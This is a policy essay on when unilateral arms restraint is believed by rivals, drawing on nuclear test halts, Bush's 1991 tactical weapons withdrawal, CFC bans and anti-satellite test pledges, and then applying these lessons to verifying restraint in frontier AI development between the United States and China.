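| Long-range land missiles | Take those due for retirement under START off alert | Take 503 off alert |
| Missile submarines | No change | Retire three more, with 48 launchers |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile long-range missiles and a short-range missile for bombers and its tactical version | Stop work on a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers; build no more rail launchers |

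Gorbachev also declared a one-year halt in nuclear testing, which helped bring about the American moratorium of 1992. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, replied the next day.

### Why Bush acted

Bush's main worry was the safety of Soviet weapons. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials had detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to take power. The coup failed after three days, but while it lasted nobody in Washington could be sure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet Union was also starting to break apart. Thousands of portable warheads spread over a collapsing state were a greater danger to the United States than the same warheads in a few guarded depots, and Bush could make it easier for Gorbachev to collect them.

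That gave Gorbachev's officials good evidence that Bush feared the danger, but less evidence that he would make sacrifices to reduce it, because he wanted most of the cuts anyway. The federal deficit had reached $200 billion, and Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, recalled Bush wondering whether changes to the armed forces could reduce spending and show that Washington understood how much the world had changed. The navy was already interested in taking nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships. Some NATO allies wanted the short-range weapons out of Europe, and precise conventional weapons had just performed well in the Gulf War. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, called the tactical missile "a terrible program" when he told NATO's secretary general that Bush was cancelling it.

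Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was less enthusiastic because he and his staff thought that nuclear weapons based abroad and at sea were essential for protecting and reassuring allies. But according to an official account of the decision, refusal "was not an option" once Bush had made up his mind. Bush overruled a reluctant department, and because part of it no longer wanted the weapons, giving them up was a modest sacrifice at most.

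### A few hours' notice

Bush took more care than Gorbachev had in 1985 to tell his rival before he told the public. On the morning of 27 September James Collins, the senior American diplomat in Moscow, briefed Gorbachev on the plan. Bush then telephoned Gorbachev to explain it and hear his reaction. He also called Yeltsin, with whom he had never discussed an arms control initiative before. Gorbachev did the same for Bush on 5 October, calling him an hour before going on television.

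Bidgood and Revill suggest that this personal approach may have helped. If it did, the amount of notice was not the reason. Koch (2018) writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that Soviet and allied leaders learned of the plan just hours before the announcement, too late for detailed consultation. Reagan had more notice of Gorbachev's testing halt, in a letter he received a day before the broadcast, but his officials still complained of a publicity stunt.

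The two leaders' relationship had changed more than the procedure had. In 1985 Gorbachev had been in office for only a few months, and American officials hardly knew him. Bush had known him since that year, and their governments had since worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and signed START in July. Bush's offer was also easier to accept. According to Koch, only Bush's proposals for talks and for a formal agreement on long-range missiles depended on Soviet consent. The United States could destroy its own artillery shells whether or not Gorbachev trusted Bush.

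### Doubters in Moscow

Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, wrote in his diary that many senior Soviet political and military officials doubted that the American proposal was genuine and had to hear arguments for a positive reply. He was writing privately and had little reason to invent their doubts.

Saving money seems to have been one argument for Gorbachev's measures. The Soviet economy was in crisis, and on 16 October an official of the Communist Party's defence industry department estimated that the measures would save about 11 billion roubles, which Bidgood and Revill put at about $263 million at the time. An official could want those savings while still distrusting Bush's motives. Chernyaev reports that the government also seriously considered giving up all its nuclear bombers, until the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, a former air force officer, refused.

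The Soviets also gave up less than the list suggests. They had finished a long modernization programme, and Gorbachev had already planned to cut weapons production by nearly a fifth. Pavel Podvig's history of Soviet nuclear forces indicates that by 1991 they had no new strategic missile under development. If that is right, Gorbachev may have given up nothing by promising to stop work on a small mobile missile.

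Gorbachev answered quickly and warmly. He went beyond Bush's requests by cutting submarines and offering to go below the START limits, but he declined some of them, such as abandoning land missiles with several warheads. His response is reasonable evidence that he did not think Bush was setting a trap. But it also fits a leader with no money, surplus weapons and doubtful control over his own country, to whom Bush had given a good reason to make cuts he already needed to make.

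### Cuts without a treaty

The Americans carried out some of their promises within a day. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2012) describes bomber crews at Grand Forks in North Dakota starting their engines on the morning of 28 September and taxiing away from the alert area. Crews did the same at all eleven Strategic Air Command bases, and by evening no American bomber was on alert for the first time in more than thirty years. Foreign satellites could see the aircraft move, so the signal was clear, but the bombers could easily have moved back. Destroying warheads was slower and much harder to reverse. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, partly because of other decisions.

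Russian compliance is harder to judge. Bidgood and Revill say only that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia took up every measure Bush suggested, which does not show whether Russia kept its own promises. The initiatives gave neither government a right to inspect the other. Satellites can watch ships, aircraft and missile launchers, but they cannot count artillery shells inside a depot.

The vague wording of some pledges made them even harder to verify. Gorbachev promised to eliminate "some" of the warheads from ships, naval aircraft and air-defence missiles, and Bush promised to destroy "many" of the US naval warheads. Neither gave a number, so finding a store full of old naval warheads would not have shown a foreign government that either promise had been broken. The pledges to eliminate nuclear artillery shells and tactical missile warheads were definite, but checking them would also have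 required inspectors.

Gorbachev proposed that both countries eliminate all their tactical naval weapons and put the bombs and missiles of their tactical air forces into central storage, but they never agreed to do so, and no treaty has since limited either side's tactical nuclear weapons. The initiatives did help prepare the way for START II, a second agreement on long-range weapons, and for a programme in which Americans helped Russia secure and dismantle its warheads.

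Bush did not think he had time to negotiate a treaty in 1991. START had taken more than ten years to negotiate and sign, and the Soviet Union lasted less than three months after his speech. Acting without a treaty was faster, but it left later governments with pledges that had no inspections, no totals and no procedure for leaving.

### A pledge not to shoot down satellites

Germ stocks and warheads are easy to hide, but anyone with good radar can detect the debris when a missile destroys a satellite. Russia blew up one of its own dead satellites in November 2021. American trackers counted more than 1,500 pieces of debris, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched at satellites from the ground, a ship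 or an aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes the State Department's claim that the commitment was "verifiable and attributable by many parties".

Canada made the same pledge in May 2022 and New Zealand in July. Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea followed by October, and Australia, France and Switzerland by the end of the year. The Netherlands, Austria and Italy joined in early 2023 (*3 more countries pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests*, 2023). Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* later counted 37 countries besides the United States that had made the pledge.

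None of those 37 had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile. According to Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022), only the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia, China, and India have done so, and Russia, China and India have not joined. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against it and India abstaining. Like the countries without CFC plants that banned CFC sprays, the followers could support the American position without giving anything up.

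The Americans also gave up little by making the pledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that a country can show that such a weapon works without destroying anything in orbit. Satellites follow predictable paths, so they are easier to hit than incoming warheads, and tests of missile defences use much the same equipment. Washington probably made the promise because it was already confident that it could hit a satellite. It also criticized Chinese and Russian tests without mentioning its own, the latest of which was in 2008.

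The United States depends heavily on satellites, so there is no reason to doubt that it worries about debris. Moscow and Beijing could accept this and still see a rule that restricted them more than it restricted the Americans. They want a treaty banning weapons in orbit, which would block Golden Dome, the American missile defence plan that includes interceptors in space. Washington calls such bans unworkable and prefers rules of behaviour. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values. The Americans and Europeans did the same with their rival proposals on CFCs.

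Congress has not made the pledge law, although it once went further. In 1985, two years after Yuri Andropov declared a Soviet halt, it barred tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from them. In December 2022 two members introduced resolutions supporting the UN vote, but these lapsed, and any president can still drop the pledge without asking Congress.

By late 2026 the United States had kept to the pledge but was doing little to support it. In July its delegate presented seven proposals for responsible conduct to a UN working group on space, and none of them mentioned the pledge. In September the air force secretary, Troy Meink, disclosed that the United States had weapons in orbit. *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026) reported that China had tested an orbital anti-satellite weapon without leaving dangerous debris. CBS News' *Pentagon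 confirms China tested a space weapon* quotes President Trump's reply that the United States was "also testing a lot of things in space". The pledge covers none of this, because it applies only to missiles launched from the Earth that destroy their targets.

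## What made restraint believable in the cases where it was believed?

The cases so far differ in many ways, including what the restraining government gave up, what its rival could see, and how well the two governments got on. The table compares eight of them. The column on private readings covers what officials on the other side told one another, as far as cables, memoranda, diaries and recollections show it.

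| Case | Cost to the restraining state | Ease of reversal | What the rival could observe | Position in the arms or product cycle | Private notice | Prior relations | Rival's private reading | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | Low, just after a big test series | Easy | Large explosions | US ahead, with its own series about to start | None known | Hostile | Moscow wants a ban, but is no less hostile | US tested until October, then joined a halt that lasted until 1961 |
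| Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests, 1963 | Low, as underground tests went on | Easy | Atmospheric tests, reliably | Both had just finished large series | Months of secret letters | Hostile, easing after Cuba | No private record; Khrushchev praised the speech to an American | Limited treaty within two months |
| US renunciation of germ weapons, 1969 | Low, as few officials wanted them | Hard for known stocks, easy for hidden work | Known plants and stocks only | US stopping, Soviets about to expand | None known | Hostile, with talks on missiles | Military disbelief, by later recollection | Treaty in 1972 and a huge secret Soviet programme |
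| US ban on CFC sprays, 1978 | Moderate, mostly for CFC makers | Unlikely once firms had converted | Law, factories and sales | US leaving sprays, Europe dependent on them | Open rule-making and a 1977 meeting | Allies and competitors | Officials weighed the science and hardly mentioned motive | A European cut that firms had nearly made already |
| Gorbachev's test halt, 1985–87 | Real, and his generals were uneasy | Easy | Large explosions | Soviet modernization slowing, American in full swing | One day | Poor, starting to thaw | Propaganda | More than 20 US tests, then talks on verification |
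| Bush's withdrawal of tactical weapons, 1991 | Modest, as many were unwanted | Easy for bombers, hard for destroyed warheads | Ships and aircraft, but not depots | Both at the end of a build-up | A few hours, with a telephone call | Good | Gorbachev welcomed it, many officials doubted it | Matching cuts in eight days, but no treaty on these weapons |
| Soviet, then Russian, test halt, 1991 | Low, with the main site lost | Easy on paper | Large explosions | Both at the end of a build-up | One hour | Good | No known debate about sincerity | US moratorium in 1992 |
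| US pledge on anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low, with the weapon already proven | Easy | Debris, by many states | US, Russia and China had all tested | None known | Poor | No private record | 37 followers, none of which had ever tested |

### What rivals did believe

Rivals often believed that the other side was sincere about a particular issue, but no single act of restraint in these cases made a suspicious government trusting. Philip Farley of the State Department accepted in 1958 that Moscow wanted a test ban. European officials had the American ozone research and little reason to doubt that Americans took it seriously. Soviet officials in 1991 could see why Bush was afraid of warheads scattered across a collapsing state. Each of these observers could name a selfish reason for the restraint, whether it was keeping the bomb from China, preventing skin cancer at home or getting Soviet weapons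 under guard.

A selfish motive that the rival could see seems to have made restraint more believable than sacrifice did. When a rival could not find such a motive, it assumed a worse one. Reagan's officials concluded that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing to win applause and slow American weapons development, because they could see nothing else it gained. Soviet generals who were about to expand their own germ weapons programme probably found it hard to believe that the Americans had given theirs up because it was nearly useless.

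This kind of belief doesn't amount to reassurance, since a selfish motive may also be a hostile one.

### Testing the UN institute's conditions

Bidgood and Revill draw practical advice from the cases of 1969, 1985 and 1991. To win trust, a government should talk to its rival privately before going public. To get the rival to reciprocate, it should act when both sides are at similar stages of modernization, choose steps that are costly and hard to reverse, and build on recent agreements. To reach a new treaty, it should define its restraint clearly, show publicly that it has kept its word, and link the step to negotiations.

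The eight cases give the least support to the idea that restraint is believed because it involves sacrifice. Gorbachev halted nuclear tests for 19 months from 1985 while his generals worried, and Washington called it propaganda. Bush gave up weapons that parts of his own armed forces no longer wanted, and Moscow matched him within days. The size of the sacrifice might still matter when other things are equal, since governments on good terms may need only a small gesture and governments on bad terms a huge one.

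Bowen's alternative, that leaders persuade by risking their own political position, does not explain 1985 either. Nor does it explain 1993, when Clinton overruled his defense secretary and his top general to stop nuclear testing, and China tested three months later. Bowen's own evidence comes from other cases and may be stronger there. It includes Soviet troop reductions in 1956, 1960 and 1988, which he classes as sunk costs. He judges that the Americans misread the first and read the other two correctly, so the kind of cost alone cannot explain the difference.

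Irreversible steps have a similarly weak record. Nixon's government destroyed its stocks and converted its plants, which is very hard to undo, yet the Soviet military apparently did not believe that the programme was over. Gorbachev answered Bush in 1991 before the Americans could have destroyed many warheads. By then he had mostly seen bombers leaving the alert line, which was easy to undo. Irreversibility may matter more for keeping a bargain going than for starting one, although even that is doubtful. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill, the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar points out that India and Pakistan have both kept the moratoria they declared after testing in 1998. They have done so without a treaty on the subject and through repeated crises.

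The best-supported condition for restraint to be believed is that both sides were at similar stages of modernization. In 1985 the American programme was running at full pace while the Soviet one was slowing, and Washington refused to join the Soviet testing halt. By 1991 both had finished modernizing, and each side cut its weapons. Both had also just completed hundreds of tests when they agreed on the limited test ban treaty of 1963. The 1958 testing halt favoured the side that was ahead, and the side that was behind broke it. India and Pakistan tested in the same month and stopped together. The CFC case also fits if we compare product cycles instead of arms cycles, since the two sides were at different stages. American firms were abandoning CFC sprays while European CFC makers still depended on them.

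However, similar timing is a better explanation of why rivals reciprocate than of why they believe each other. A government that has just finished its own programme can stop easily, whatever it thinks of the other side. Bidgood and Revill accordingly list this condition under reciprocation, not trust. Similar timing doesn't guarantee reciprocation either. Russia and China had both destroyed satellites with missiles by 2022, as the United States had, but neither has joined the American pledge. Similar timing is also easy to find in hindsight, because anyone who knows that two governments reached an agreement will look for ways in which their programmes had levelled off.

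Private notice is harder to judge, because one day's notice failed in 1985 and a few hours' notice worked in 1991. The months of secret letters before Kennedy's speech are better evidence that it helps. A more recent Russian case is evidence against it. In February 2019, just after the United States announced it was leaving the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region before the Americans did. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst, writes in the same annex that Vladimir Putin sent personal letters about the promise to the leaders of several dozen states that September and later offered mutual inspections. Washington showed no interest until early 2022, and Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025.

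The letters may have failed because they followed the public announcement by seven months, but a likelier reason is that the United States accused Russia of already breaking the treaty that the moratorium was meant to replace. Stefanovich thinks the moratorium still slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, though he acknowledges the argument that Russia lacked the industry to build the missiles.

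Besides advising private notice, Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, argues that governments harm their own initiatives by rushing to claim credit, and that Washington should let states outside the great-power rivalry propose new rules. In a small precedent, a Swedish delegate put forward the American and European compromise on CFC limits.

The advice about treaties is better supported. Kennedy announced his pledge together with talks in Moscow, and a treaty followed within two months. Nixon endorsed a British draft when he renounced germ weapons, and a treaty based partly on that draft opened for signature less than three years later. Bush cut tactical weapons without offering a draft treaty on them, and nobody has written one since. A draft gives the rival specific terms that it can accept without trusting anybody, as the Soviet Union did in 1972. But governments also tend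 to offer drafts when they already expect agreement, so a draft may be a sign that agreement was likely as well as a cause of it.

Evidence that a country has kept its word reassures a rival only if the rival would notice a breach. Christopher Park, writing on germ weapons in the same annex, concludes that no amount of openness can prove that a country has no programme of any kind, because forbidden and legitimate biology look so much alike. He thinks a government could still show that it is not preparing to use such weapons on a large scale in battle, since such use would require doctrine, training and exercises. On this view, Nixon's officials might have reassured Soviet visitors more by showing them how American troops trained than by showing them a converted laboratory.

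### Good relations and everything else at once

Bush's withdrawal is the clearest success in the table, and nearly every favourable condition was present. Relations were good, the two leaders knew each other, both build-ups were over, the two governments had signed START two months earlier, both were short of money, and Bush telephoned first. In 1985 none of these conditions held, except that Gorbachev had also made private contact, by letter. Comparing the two cases therefore cannot show which conditions mattered. Bidgood and Revill accept that they cannot separate the effects of the telephone call, the friendship and the size of the cuts, but suspect that all three helped. They also conclude that "a fair amount of trust and mutual respect must already exist" for a rival to read such signals correctly.

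The United States and the European Community had cooperated as allies for decades, yet most of the Community did not follow the American ban on CFC sprays. Good relations were therefore not enough when matching the restraint would have hurt the ally's industry. The superpowers reached a limited treaty in 1963, eight months after coming close to war, so good relations were not necessary either, at least when each side could detect violations with its own instruments. There is no known case of a government making large, unverifiable cuts to match a rival it deeply distrusted.

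Past conduct is one part of good relations that researchers have isolated. Patell and Guest cite a study by Dafoe and two co-authors for the finding that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible. Gorbachev inherited the opposite reputation from Khrushchev, who had ended the previous testing halt with a huge test series when Gorbachev was still a provincial official.

### Why observers miss costly signals

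A signal meant to create trust, then, works only if trust already exists. The standard theory treats a signal's cost as a property of the signal itself, so every observer should draw roughly the same lesson from it. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun 2019) tested whether observers instead judge a signal by what they already believe. It used two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The people most likely to revise their opinion of Iran were those who needed reassurance least, and the costly signals made Americans disagree more.

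A calculation with invented figures shows why this is a problem for signalling theory. One official gives a 60% chance that a rival is sincere and another gives 20%. Both see an act that 60% of sincere governments and 15% of insincere ones would carry out. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to about 86% and the second to 50%, which narrows the gap between them from 40 points to 36. But if the suspicious official tells himself that 50% of insincere governments would have done the same, he moves only to 23%, and the gap grows to 63 points.

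The suspicious official may have good grounds for thinking that an insincere government would do the same, as Americans thought they had in 1985. Kertzer and colleagues interpret their results as motivated scepticism, in which people dismiss evidence because it does not suit them. In a real dispute, an outsider would struggle to tell this from a sincere difference of judgement.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found that they took another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubted the credibility of its friendlier ones. If officials think like this, a state that tests a weapon and then stops will lose more trust by testing than it regains by stopping. But these studies sampled ordinary Americans, and officials have more information, more experience and colleagues who argue with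 them.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how officials in the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions, and how British officials judged Nazi Germany's before the Second World War. It compares three explanations, in which observers judge an adversary by its military capabilities, by its behaviour, or by whatever their own expectations and jobs lead them to notice. Yarhi-Milo found strong support for the last explanation, which she calls selective attention, and mixed support for the others.

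According to Yarhi-Milo, political leaders sometimes ignore costly signals and give more weight to less costly but vivid information, meaning information that is personal and emotionally involving. Intelligence agencies focus on the indicators they are expert in. In *Summary and Implications*, the closing chapter of her book, she adds that leaders also rely on their own theories of how the world works and on their existing attitude towards the adversary.

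American reactions to Gorbachev's halt fit this account well. The analysts who noticed that he was struggling to justify the halt at home were those whose job was to monitor Soviet broadcasts. Reagan, who already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, responded more warmly to the plan for abolishing them than to the halt. By 1991 Bush and Gorbachev had known each other for six years, and personal acquaintance is the sort of information that leaders trust in Yarhi-Milo's account.

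Officials can also find meaning in trivial things. Bowen opens his dissertation with a White House conversation from March 1972, in which Richard Nixon and his chief arms negotiator, Gerard Smith, tried to work out whether the Soviets were serious about a missile agreement. Smith reported that the Soviet delegation was working more normal hours and drinking less. That may have been a sensible clue, closer in Jervis's terms to an index than to a signal, since the Soviets had little reason to stage it.

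### Can a rival know intentions at all?

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, thinks better observers would not solve the problem. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014/15) he argues that a state can rarely be confident that another means it no harm. Only a few people know a government's intentions, and they have reason to hide them. Outsiders have to judge by what the government does, such as making speeches, forming alliances and setting arms policy, and a hostile government could do nearly all of these things as easily as a friendly one. Intentions may also change after others have read them correctly.

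Several of the cases support him, including France's return to testing under a new president and the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

Rosato's argument is strongest against claims of certainty, but governments rarely need certainty. Andrew Kydd, one of several scholars who replied to Rosato, had already built a theory of reassurance around this point in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In Kydd's model, a government trusts another when it thinks the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. It cooperates when it considers this likely enough, given what it could gain and lose.

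In a simplified version, suppose a government gains 2 if both sides restrain themselves, loses 3 if it restrains itself and the rival takes advantage, and gets 0 by carrying on as before. If p is the chance that the rival will reciprocate, restraint is worthwhile when 2p − 3(1 − p) is greater than 0, so p must exceed 60%. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. With the same gain, p would have to exceed 90% if the possible loss were 18, as it might be with a decisive weapon, but only 20% if the loss were 0.5.

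Low thresholds explain much of the table. Gorbachev risked little in 1991 by giving up nuclear artillery shells, so he could match Bush even though many of his officials were doubtful. The 1963 treaty covered only tests that each side could detect for itself, which kept the possible loss small. Patell and Guest make a similar point about the opposite extreme, where states fear that a rival may soon be able to destroy them. Making those states more confident that they would survive might be enough to stop them from starting a preventive war.

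Kydd also explains that a government can raise a rival's estimate by making a gesture that would hurt an exploiter more than it would hurt a government that only wants security. The gesture has to be big enough that an exploiter would refuse to make it, but not so big that a well-meaning government would be afraid to. He applies the model to the end of the Cold War and gives much of the credit to large Soviet concessions such as the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the troop cuts announced in 1988.

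The size of a sacrifice is a less useful test of sincerity than whether it would be greater for an aggressive government than for a peaceful one. This helps explain why the testing halt of 1985 accomplished so little. Removing tanks from central Europe is a much greater sacrifice for a government that hopes to invade. Stopping nuclear tests delays new warheads whatever the government intends, and it leaves the army where it was. An American who worried about Soviet aggression could therefore accept that Gorbachev was making a sacrifice and still learn little about his intentions. Bush's withdrawal of tactical weapons from Europe and from ships was a better signal, because an attacker would have wanted those weapons close to Soviet forces.

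Rosato can reply that a patient exploiter would accept even a heavy loss for a large enough prize. Patell and Guest find the same difficulty with overwhelming power.

### When one country's cut makes others cut less

Economists who study pollution have found that unilateral restraint can also fail when no one misreads it. In *Global Environmental Problems* (1991), Michael Hoel considered countries that share an environmental problem and know one another's circumstances. If one country cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires, the problem becomes a little less serious for everyone. The others then have less reason to cut further, so they pollute more than they otherwise would.

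In an example with invented figures, two countries each value the next unit of cuts at 12 minus the total that both have already made. Each country's own next unit costs as much as the number of units it has made, so the fourth costs about 4. The second country cuts until value equals cost, which happens when its cut is half the difference between 12 and the first country's cut. If the first country cuts by 4, the second also cuts by 4, for a total of 8. If the first cuts by 6 out of concern for the planet, the second cuts by only 3. The total rises to 9, so the second country's smaller cut offsets half of the first's extra effort.

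Hoel's result for countries that negotiate is worse. Each country's bargaining strength depends on what would happen if the talks failed. If one country has promised to cut emissions regardless of the outcome, failure would harm the others less, and the resulting agreement can leave total emissions higher than if that country had promised nothing.

The Montreal negotiations partly fit this pattern. The United States had already given up CFC sprays and did not ask for credit for doing so, while the Europeans could meet much of their obligation by giving up theirs. The United States still got a strong treaty, partly because it could threaten trade restrictions, which Hoel's basic model leaves out. We cannot know whether Europeans would have cut more in the early 1980s without the American ban.

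Hoel assumed that everybody knows what cutting emissions costs. Later economists, including Urs Steiner Brandt in *Unilateral Actions* (2004), dropped that assumption. If one country knows more than the others about the cost, and costs are similar everywhere, then its large early cut is a sign that cutting is cheap. Suppose the second country in the example wrongly believes that costs rise twice as fast as they do. When the first country cuts by 4, the second cuts by about 2.7. If the first raises its cut to 6, the second drops to 2 if it learns nothing from the increase, but goes up to 3 if it realizes that costs are lower than it thought.

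The early cut therefore reduces the need for further action, but it also shows the other country that action is affordable. Although the American spray ban did show this, the Europeans were slow to act on it, partly because their CFC makers depended more on sprays and would have lost more than the American example suggested.

In a problem like ozone depletion, being believed can even be a disadvantage. If a government convinces others that it is deeply afraid of the damage, they can infer that it will probably keep cutting whatever they do, and leave the work to it. An arms race is different because a state that stops building missiles makes its rival safer. A rival that was arming out of fear may then want fewer missiles too, though one that was arming to dominate would want to press ahead. In the weapons cases, therefore, the restraining state needs its rival to believe it. In the ozone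 case, American leaders might have done better if other governments had believed them about the science but doubted that the United States would keep cutting alone.

### A small and selected sample

Eight cases cannot settle which conditions matter. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so eight cases cover at most half of the combinations. The cases are also not independent. Six are steps that Washington and Moscow took towards each other, the two from 1991 were parts of a single exchange, and American officials in 1985 reacted partly to their memory of 1961. Bidgood and Revill warn that their three cases limit how far anyone can generalize.

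The sample is also biased, in more than one direction. Historians tend to write about restraint that led to something or failed dramatically, and to miss states that quietly stopped doing something and got no reply. Governments probably also announce restraint when they expect a good reception, which would make it look more effective than it is. On the other hand, Bidgood and Revill observe that states turn to unilateral steps when distrust has made cooperation impossible, which is when such steps are least likely to succeed.

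The private records are also uneven. American documents make up most of the evidence, so a rival's opinion is clearest in 1958 and 1985, when Americans were the audience. Officials also have more reason to write down suspicion than trust. Soviet opinion of Nixon rests largely on one man's recollection, and Soviet opinion of Bush on an adviser's diary. There is no private evidence of opinion in China, which went on testing until 1996 while the others had stopped or were stopping.

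## Which features of these cases carry over to artificial intelligence?

A company makes a frontier AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Engineers call the amount of calculation training compute. When the run ends, the company has a file of weights that it can copy, sell access to or keep private. A government can limit the run, the release of the model or the ways people use it, and a rival would learn something different from each kind of limit.

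### What a rival can see

CFCs stayed in the air for decades, where instruments could measure the total, and seismometers around the world can detect a nuclear explosion equivalent to more than about 500 tonnes of TNT. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Germ weapons are the most similar of the older cases, because work on them is also hard to detect from outside.

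Patell and Guest point out that a rival who wanted to be sure of American AI would have to check that the systems it has heard of are as harmless as the Americans claim, and that there are no others. Ruling out hidden systems might mean tracking large amounts of compute across the United States to find any secret data centres. The known systems are also hard to verify, since anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. American companies also want to keep their methods from Chinese competitors, and an inspector who saw enough to be certain might learn them. Khrushchev refused inspectors in the 1960s partly because he also had secrets unrelated to cheating.

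Model releases are a poor guide to what AI laboratories are doing. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes in a December 2026 analysis that the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months. A Chinese official who saw no American release for half a year could not tell a pause in development from an ordinary delay in release. Americans can see somewhat more of China's progress, because most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models.

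Chips are easier to count than training runs. On 30 November 2026 the chip designer Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, in order to make smuggling harder, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American company's count of American chips, but the technology suggests that two governments could keep a count if they agreed on who would do it.

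### Companies do the work

Private companies develop most frontier AI, as they made CFCs, whereas governments built and tested nuclear weapons. This gives a government one advantage in showing that its restraint is sincere. The companies will fight its rule in public, so foreigners can see their opposition as well as the rule, as Europeans could when DuPont opposed the spray ban.

A rule for companies may not cover the government, however. The US Defense Department has already awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and Patell and Guest expect that it could buy more powerful capabilities later. Foreign officials may also believe that American companies have closer ties to their government than they do. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly described the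 company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An official who thinks this way could see a limit on companies as cover for a military programme, or mistake one company's business decision to pause for a move by Washington.

CSET adds that companies' interests may conflict with those of their home country, and that simultaneous signals can contradict one another. If a president announces restraint in the same week that a chief executive promises investors faster progress, the combined message is muddled.

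Even if the Chinese government fully believed the Americans, it would still have to impose a limit on firms that might not survive it, a problem European ministers also had with their CFC plants. According to Mint, the smaller Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money.

### Going back on it

An American firm that had rebuilt its factory to fill cans with propane had no reason to return to CFCs. A company that stops training AI models keeps its chips, staff and saved weights, and could probably start again within weeks. AI is more like nuclear testing in this respect, but staying ready to resume costs far less than it cost the United States after 1963, because an AI company can rent out its chips in the meantime.

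A law is harder to drop than a company's promise or a president's order, because a legislature has to vote again. But a rival who wants to know how long a limit on AI will last has to judge American politics, since factories and equipment provide little evidence, unlike in the case of CFC sprays.

### What would the United States lose?

ChinaTalk disputes the assumption, held by many Americans, that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would carry on at the same pace and overtake them. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. It calls this learning "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. A Chinese company can train its model on an American model's answers, which is called distillation. It can also buy training data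 months later at a fraction of the price, copy methods that others have shown to work, or steal secrets.

The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index of capability. It finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Estimates based on a single model are rough. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from April 2025, which implies a lag of seven and a half months. But Epoch's margin of error for V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The lower figure is close to the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the higher one to that of xAI's Grok 4, from July, so the lag could have been anywhere from under five months to nine.

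Later estimates mostly fall in the same range. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, a US government testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, but adds that the centre probably has a political agenda. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch comparison of two newer models that puts the lag at six to seven months, and says it could grow to nine. Epoch also counts from public release, and ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because American companies hold models back longer than Chinese ones.

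The 13-month figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank. By its estimate, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation reduces this lead by about six and a half months.

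Progress depends on multiplying compute, so IFP's figures give a rule of thumb. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript that draws on the same estimate, says distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or six and a half months, so the figures agree. If the rule held, an American limit that halved the companies' compute would shorten the lead by about three months. A limit that removed three-quarters would shorten it by six and a half, which is nearly all of it. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting compute would take away a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

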